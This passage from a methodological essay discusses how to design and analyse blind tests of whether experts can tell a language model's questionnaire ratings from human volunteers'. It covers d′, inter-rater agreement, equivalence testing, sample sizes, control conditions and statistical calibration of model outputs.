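where z is the inverse of the bell curve function Φ. It is 0 for 50%, 0.52 for 70% and −0.52 for 30%. Judges who call 70% of the model's sheets and 50% of people's sheets "model" therefore have a d′ of 0.52 − 0, or 0.52. Their bias is minus half the sum of the two z values, or −0.26, and the minus sign means that they lean towards "model".

With equal numbers of sheets from each source, these judges are right 60% of the time. More suspicious judges might call 95% of the model's sheets and 87% of people's sheets "model". Their d′ is also 0.52, but they are right only 54% of the time. Their percent correct is lower because they are more inclined to answer "model", even though they distinguish the sources equally well.

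Unequal numbers of sheets from the two sources also distort percent correct, as they did for Rathi and colleagues' judges. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of language models as judges, points out that this imbalance doesn't affect d′, because the hit rate and false-alarm rate are each calculated from only one source.

Judges often lean towards answering "human". *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) reports this for social media posts. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a slight lean of the same kind in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*. In their study, 786 people did tasks by text chat in groups of three, without knowing that some teammates were AI agents. Asked afterwards, participants called 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human ones "AI", which gives a d′ of about 0.12 (95% confidence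 interval from just below 0 to 0.26).

The wording of the question can also change d′. In *Beyond pass or fail*, people read pairs of answers, one written by a person and one by GPT-5. Those asked to pick the AI's answer had a d′ of 0.77, while those asked to pick the person's answer from the same pairs had a d′ of 0.27. Experimenters should therefore choose one question in advance and report it with the result.

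### Agreement among judges

If two experts read the same sheets, they will agree on some of them by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, November 2026) reported early results from a study in which AI experts judged whether short messages to chatbots came from real users or a model. Half were real, and a model had rewritten the other half in the voice of an invented user. Two experts judged the same ten German messages, and two judged the same ten Vietnamese ones. The counts below follow from the published percentages and kappas.

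| Verdicts on the same message | German | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| Both experts said "human" | 5 | 4 |
| Only one expert said "human" | 1 + 1 | 3 + 1 |
| Both experts said "model" | 3 | 2 |

The German experts agreed on 8 of 10 messages. Each said "human" six times, so they would have agreed on 52% by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and kappa was (0.80 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.58. The Vietnamese experts agreed on 6 of 10. One said "human" seven times and the other five, so chance agreement was 50% and kappa was (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20.

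Ten messages are far too few to show that German messages are easier to judge consistently than Vietnamese ones. If one German expert had answered differently on two messages, kappa could have dropped from 0.58 to 0.17. A rough 95% interval for kappa runs from 0.07 to 1 for German and from −0.41 to 0.81 for Vietnamese. With 100 messages and the same rates of agreement, the German interval would narrow to about 0.42 to 0.75.

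Experts who agree more with each other are not necessarily more accurate. The German pair had a higher kappa than the other pair, but both pairs were right in 12 of their 20 verdicts.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges who read the same sheets. A panel usually needs Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of judges, even if each reads a different selection. On a rating scale, it can also count a disagreement between 3 and 4 as smaller than one between 0 and 9. For the messages above, alpha is 0.60 for German and 0.21 for Vietnamese, nearly the same as the kappa values.

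### "Not above chance" and "indistinguishable"

Across all languages, the experts in Doan and colleagues' study were right in 47 of 85 verdicts, or 55.3%. The 95% interval runs from 44.7% to 65.4%, so the result does not differ significantly from guessing, but it is also compatible with experts being right nearly two-thirds of the time.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call reading "not significant" as "no difference" one of the most widespread mistakes in science. A non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the study was too small or the data too variable to detect one. With only 20 verdicts, a panel whose true accuracy is 70% would, more than half the time, not score significantly above chance. Researchers could therefore make a model more likely to pass by recruiting very few judges.

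*Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical test can show that a difference is exactly zero. A test can show that the difference is too small to matter, if the researchers first say how small that is. For back pain on a 100-millimetre scale, one common choice is 9 millimetres, because patients start to say they feel "slightly better" at roughly that point.

Lakens (2017) describes the usual procedure, two one-sided tests, in *Equivalence Tests*. Suppose experimenters decide that an accuracy within ten points of 50% is close enough to guessing. One test has to rule out an accuracy of 40% or lower, and the other an accuracy of 60% or higher. If each uses the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 40% and 60%.

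The table applies both kinds of test to three studies. For Yan and colleagues, it leaves out the "not sure" answers and gives AI and human teammates equal weight. The third study, *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), has a different design. Judges saw two documents, one by a writer the experimenters had warned about AI detection and one by a writer they had not warned, and picked the one that seemed human-written. The table shows how often they picked the warned writer's document.

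| Study | Verdicts | Result | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Within ten points of 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doan and colleagues | 85 | 55.3% | 45 to 65% | 46 to 64% | No | Not shown |
| Yan and colleagues | 1,315 | 52.3% | 49.7 to 54.9% | 50.1 to 54.5% | No | Yes |
| *Can Humans Detect AI?* | 1,999 | 54.1% | 51.9 to 56.3% | 52.3 to 56.0% | Yes | Yes |

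An ordinary significance test would find no significant effect in either of the first two studies, although the first settles almost nothing and the second rules out all but a small effect. The third found a real but small effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a psychological study that used both tests, describes such effects as too small to care about. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat all verdicts as independent.

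Ten points is an arbitrary margin, and more generous than it sounds. An accuracy of 60% could mean that judges label 70% of the model's sheets and 50% of people's sheets "model", a gap of twenty points. The meaning of the margin also depends on the length of the sheet. Judges who are right 60% of the time about single answers could in principle be right about 95% of the time about sheets of forty independent answers. It would be better to base the margin on how well judges can tell groups of people apart. If psychologists can tell British volunteers' sheets from American ones 58% of the time, experimenters could test whether the model's sheets are any easier to identify.

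### How many verdicts and experts

The number of verdicts needed for an equivalence test of one percentage is

n = p(1 − p) × [(z₁ + z₂) / (margin − |p − 0.5|)]²

where p is the panel's true accuracy. This is the formula in Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion*, with slightly different symbols. For the 5% level z₁ is 1.645, and for a 90% chance of passing each one-sided test z₂ is 1.282. If the experts are really guessing (p = 0.5) and the margin is ten points, then

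n = 0.25 × (2.927 / 0.10)² ≈ 214

The standard error of 214 verdicts is about 3.4 points, so the 90% interval extends 5.6 points on either side of the result. The interval fits between 40% and 60% only if the result is within 4.4 points of 50%, which means 98 to 116 correct verdicts. The exact version of the test, which SAS's *Analyses in the ONESAMPLEFREQ Statement* describes alongside this approximation, gives the same range. Experts who are guessing have a 90% chance of passing each test but only about an 80% chance of passing both, because 10% of such panels will score too high and another 10% too low. A guessing panel needs about 271 verdicts to pass both tests 90% of the time.

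Planning on the assumption that experts will guess is also optimistic, because experimenters recruit psychologists hoping they can do better. If their true accuracy is 52%, the panel needs about 334 verdicts for a 90% chance of passing, and at 55% it needs about 848. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator* warns that optimistic planning most often fails near the margin, where the required sample size rises steeply.

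A stricter margin requires more sheets. If experimenters want to show that the rates at which judges call the two sources "model" are within ten points of each other, and both rates are near 50%, they need about 429 sheets from each source, or four times as many verdicts in all. In a worked example from UC Davis Health, a drug trial with the same margin needs only 219 patients per group, because its expected success rate is 85% and percentages near 50% vary more by chance.

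These figures assume independent verdicts, but experts differ in skill, so verdicts from the same expert tend to be correlated. If each expert gives m verdicts with correlation ρ, the panel needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many verdicts in total. With 20 verdicts per expert and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 1.95. The requirement then rises from 214 verdicts to about 417, which 21 experts can meet by judging 20 sheets each, for a total of 420.

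The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. It allows for sizable differences between experts, whose true accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 11 points around an average of 50%. If the correlation is 0.10, the panel needs about 31 experts. Giving each expert more sheets helps only up to a point. At a correlation of 0.05, one expert's verdicts can never count for more than 20 independent ones, so a panel of ten could not provide the equivalent of 214 independent verdicts.

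Accuracy can also average near 50% even if a few experts recognise the model reliably. Yan and colleagues calculated a d′ for each participant and concluded that everyone was about equally poor at the task. But each participant judged only two teammates, far too few to identify a good judge. With 20 verdicts per expert, experimenters can at least pick out the most promising experts and test them again on new sheets.

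### Variation between sheets and phrases

The calculation so far leaves out differences between the sheets. If one volunteer answers oddly, most experts who read her sheet will probably call it "model", so their verdicts add little to one another. Let k be the number of experts who read each sheet and ρₛ the correlation between their verdicts on it. Then N verdicts are worth about

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ + (k − 1)ρₛ]

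independent ones. Readers of the same conversation in Rathi and colleagues' study agreed with a kappa of 0.54, which suggests that ρₛ could be as high as 0.5. The table uses that value for three ways of arranging the same 420 verdicts.

| How 21 experts read 20 sheets each | Different sheets | Worth in independent verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Each sheet goes to one expert | 420 | 215 |
| Each sheet goes to two experts | 210 | 171 |
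| All experts read the same 20 sheets | 20 | 35 |

The last plan is by far the worst, although it looks the simplest. Experts may agree less about phrase ratings than readers do about conversations, but many sheets with one or two readers each would still be better than a few sheets with many readers each. Two readers per sheet are enough to measure agreement, and with that number the panel would need about 27 experts and 270 sheets, half of them from volunteers.

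More experts can't make up for a narrow choice of items. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, people and four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70B and Centaur) rated 30 short moral scenarios from −4 to 4. The models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. When small wording changes altered the scenarios' meaning, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. For example, people rated closing a lift door before an elderly neighbour could get in at −2.4, and closing it before an elderly mosquito could get in at 1.2. GPT-4o-mini rated them −3.5 and −3.3. Even a large panel would have missed this difference if it had seen only the original scenarios.

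Experimenters can draw each sheet's forty phrases from a pool of perhaps 200. The result then depends less on a few phrases, and analysts can check whether it holds across different parts of the pool. Varying the phrases also reduces the risk that an expert who sees about ten of the model's sheets could recognize them by their near-identical ratings.

### Two controls

A deliberately poor model can serve as a control to test whether the judges can detect anything at all. PARRY's random-reply version served this purpose in the 1970s, and sheets with the model's ratings shuffled can do the same for phrase ratings. If judges recognise 32 of 40 such sheets, the 95% interval for their hit rate is about 65 to 90%. This counts as detection only if the hit rate is clearly higher than the rate at which they call people's sheets "model".

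One very poor model isn't enough to test the judges, because those who notice nonsense may still miss a subtler fault. Experimenters could instead make several versions in which 5, 10, 20 or all 40 ratings are shuffled. Suppose the experts reliably catch the versions with 20 or more shuffled ratings but not those with 10. If they fail to recognise the real model, the experimenters can rule out faults as obvious as 20 shuffled ratings, but not subtler ones.

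In the other control, some experts receive the same instructions as everyone else but only volunteers' sheets. Their verdicts show how often psychologists mistake a person for a model when all the sheets come from people. Some of Yan and colleagues' groups likewise contained no AI. If the experts give a reason such as "too consistent" as often for the volunteers' sheets as for the model's, that reason is not a sign of a machine.

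Experimenters can also split the volunteers at random into two groups, secretly treat one group as "the model", and run the whole analysis. The judges' accuracy should be close to 50%. If it is 60%, something other than the answers may be revealing which group a sheet came from, such as a difference in layout between two batches. When judges compare sheets in pairs, this control also shows how often one person seems more human than another, which Jones and Bergen did not measure in their Turing tests.

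### What follows if the experts cannot tell

A model might pass a large equivalence test while the same experts easily catch the poor versions. *Beyond pass or fail* distinguishes two explanations for this result. The answers may contain no difference for anyone to find (a failure of encoding), or they may contain one that the judges don't use (a failure of readout).

In both of the large studies with good data on this point, there was a detectable difference that the judges missed. Yan and colleagues' participants scored within a few points of chance, but a program that used the style of the messages separated AI from human teammates with an AUC of 0.983. In groups of two people and one AI, it picked out the AI 95% of the time. The participants did rate the AI agents slightly lower than people for humanness (5.10 against 5.40 on a seven-point scale), but this significant difference hardly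 affected their guesses.

In *Beyond pass or fail*, a program that used 12 features of the text, such as length, typing errors and punctuation, separated people's answers from GPT-5's with 92.5% accuracy. The human judges still gave a lot of weight to length, which had distinguished GPT-4 from people but no longer distinguished GPT-5. GPT-5 was a much better judge than they were, with a d′ of about 2. Both the program and GPT-5 relied mostly on style, so their success doesn't show that the models' judgments differed from people's, but it does show that a panel can miss evidence in the answers it reads.

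The judges' failure is enough to answer some questions. For example, if a panel of psychologists can't tell AI-written survey responses from human ones, a journal can't rely on psychologists to screen them out by eye. But the same result doesn't by itself justify replacing human volunteers with the model.

Researchers often show that a model resembles people in one setting and then use it in place of people in related ones. Their evidence includes matching effects, correlations and tests in which human raters can't tell the model's responses from people's. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this heuristic validation and argue that it can never guarantee correct conclusions about people, because small errors seriously distort the results when they correlate with whatever the researcher is studying.

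Suppose British volunteers rate a set of phrases 0.4 points higher than Americans on average. A model rates the phrases 0.2 points too high when simulating British people and 0.2 points too low when simulating Americans. Its average error is zero, and no psychologist could see an error of 0.2 on a sheet of whole numbers. But the difference between the model's British and American ratings would be 0.8, twice the true difference. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2024 simulation by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate about 30% off. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

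They also cite a study by Cui and colleagues in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published experiments. The models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none, so the first figure is weaker support than it seems. Memorisation also makes good matches harder to trust, and only one of the 53 studies in a recent review had compared models with people on new scenarios.

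### Correcting the model with human data

Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration for research meant to confirm a claim about people. The researcher collects answers from both people and the model on some of the items, measures the model's error on those items, and subtracts it from the model's answers on the rest. Suppose a model's ratings of 1,000 phrases average 2.60. Volunteers rate a random 100 of these phrases at 2.20 on average, and the model rates the same 100 at 2.50. The model is 0.30 too high, so the corrected average for all 1,000 phrases is 2.30.

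Calibration does not assume that the model is accurate or human-like. A model that rated every phrase one point too high might fail a blind test, yet calibration would remove its error. Another model might produce sheets that look human to every expert but do not predict how people rate particular phrases, and it would be useless for this purpose. Calibration does require that the human answers come from the population of interest and that the model did not learn from them in training.

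The gains so far are modest. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, researchers added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The result was no more precise than 11,275 human decisions would have given, a gain of about 13%. Better models should help, but the gain is limited because individual people are hard to predict. If a model's predictions correlate at 0.5 with individual answers and there are ten predictions for every human answer, 100 human answers give about as much precision as 129 would without the model. Researchers also need enough human data to measure the model's error reliably, and that amount may be enough to make the model unnecessary.

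### Exploration as a defence

Someone who favours blind tests could reply that much research work is not confirmatory. Before a study, psychologists try out instructions, drop confusing items and decide which of many ideas to pursue, and a mistake at this stage mostly wastes time. Hullman and colleagues accept using models for this work, provided that people take part in the study that follows. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* opposes using models as participants but also recommends them for pilot testing and refining materials.

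A blind panel is well suited to this. If experts can easily pick out the model's judgments on phrases about the body but not on other phrases, researchers know not to rely on the model for phrases about the body, even for a pilot. The experts' reasons may also show what went wrong.

Researchers who pilot a study on a model can end up looking for differences that people don't show, because models tend to exaggerate effects. In four simulated experiments by Manning and colleagues, a model predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects correctly. Both mistakes were on smaller effects, which psychologists often study. Models' ratings also vary too little. If they have half the spread of people's ratings, a researcher who uses them to plan the main study will recruit only a quarter of the volunteers it needs. She should estimate the spread from a small group of real volunteers instead.
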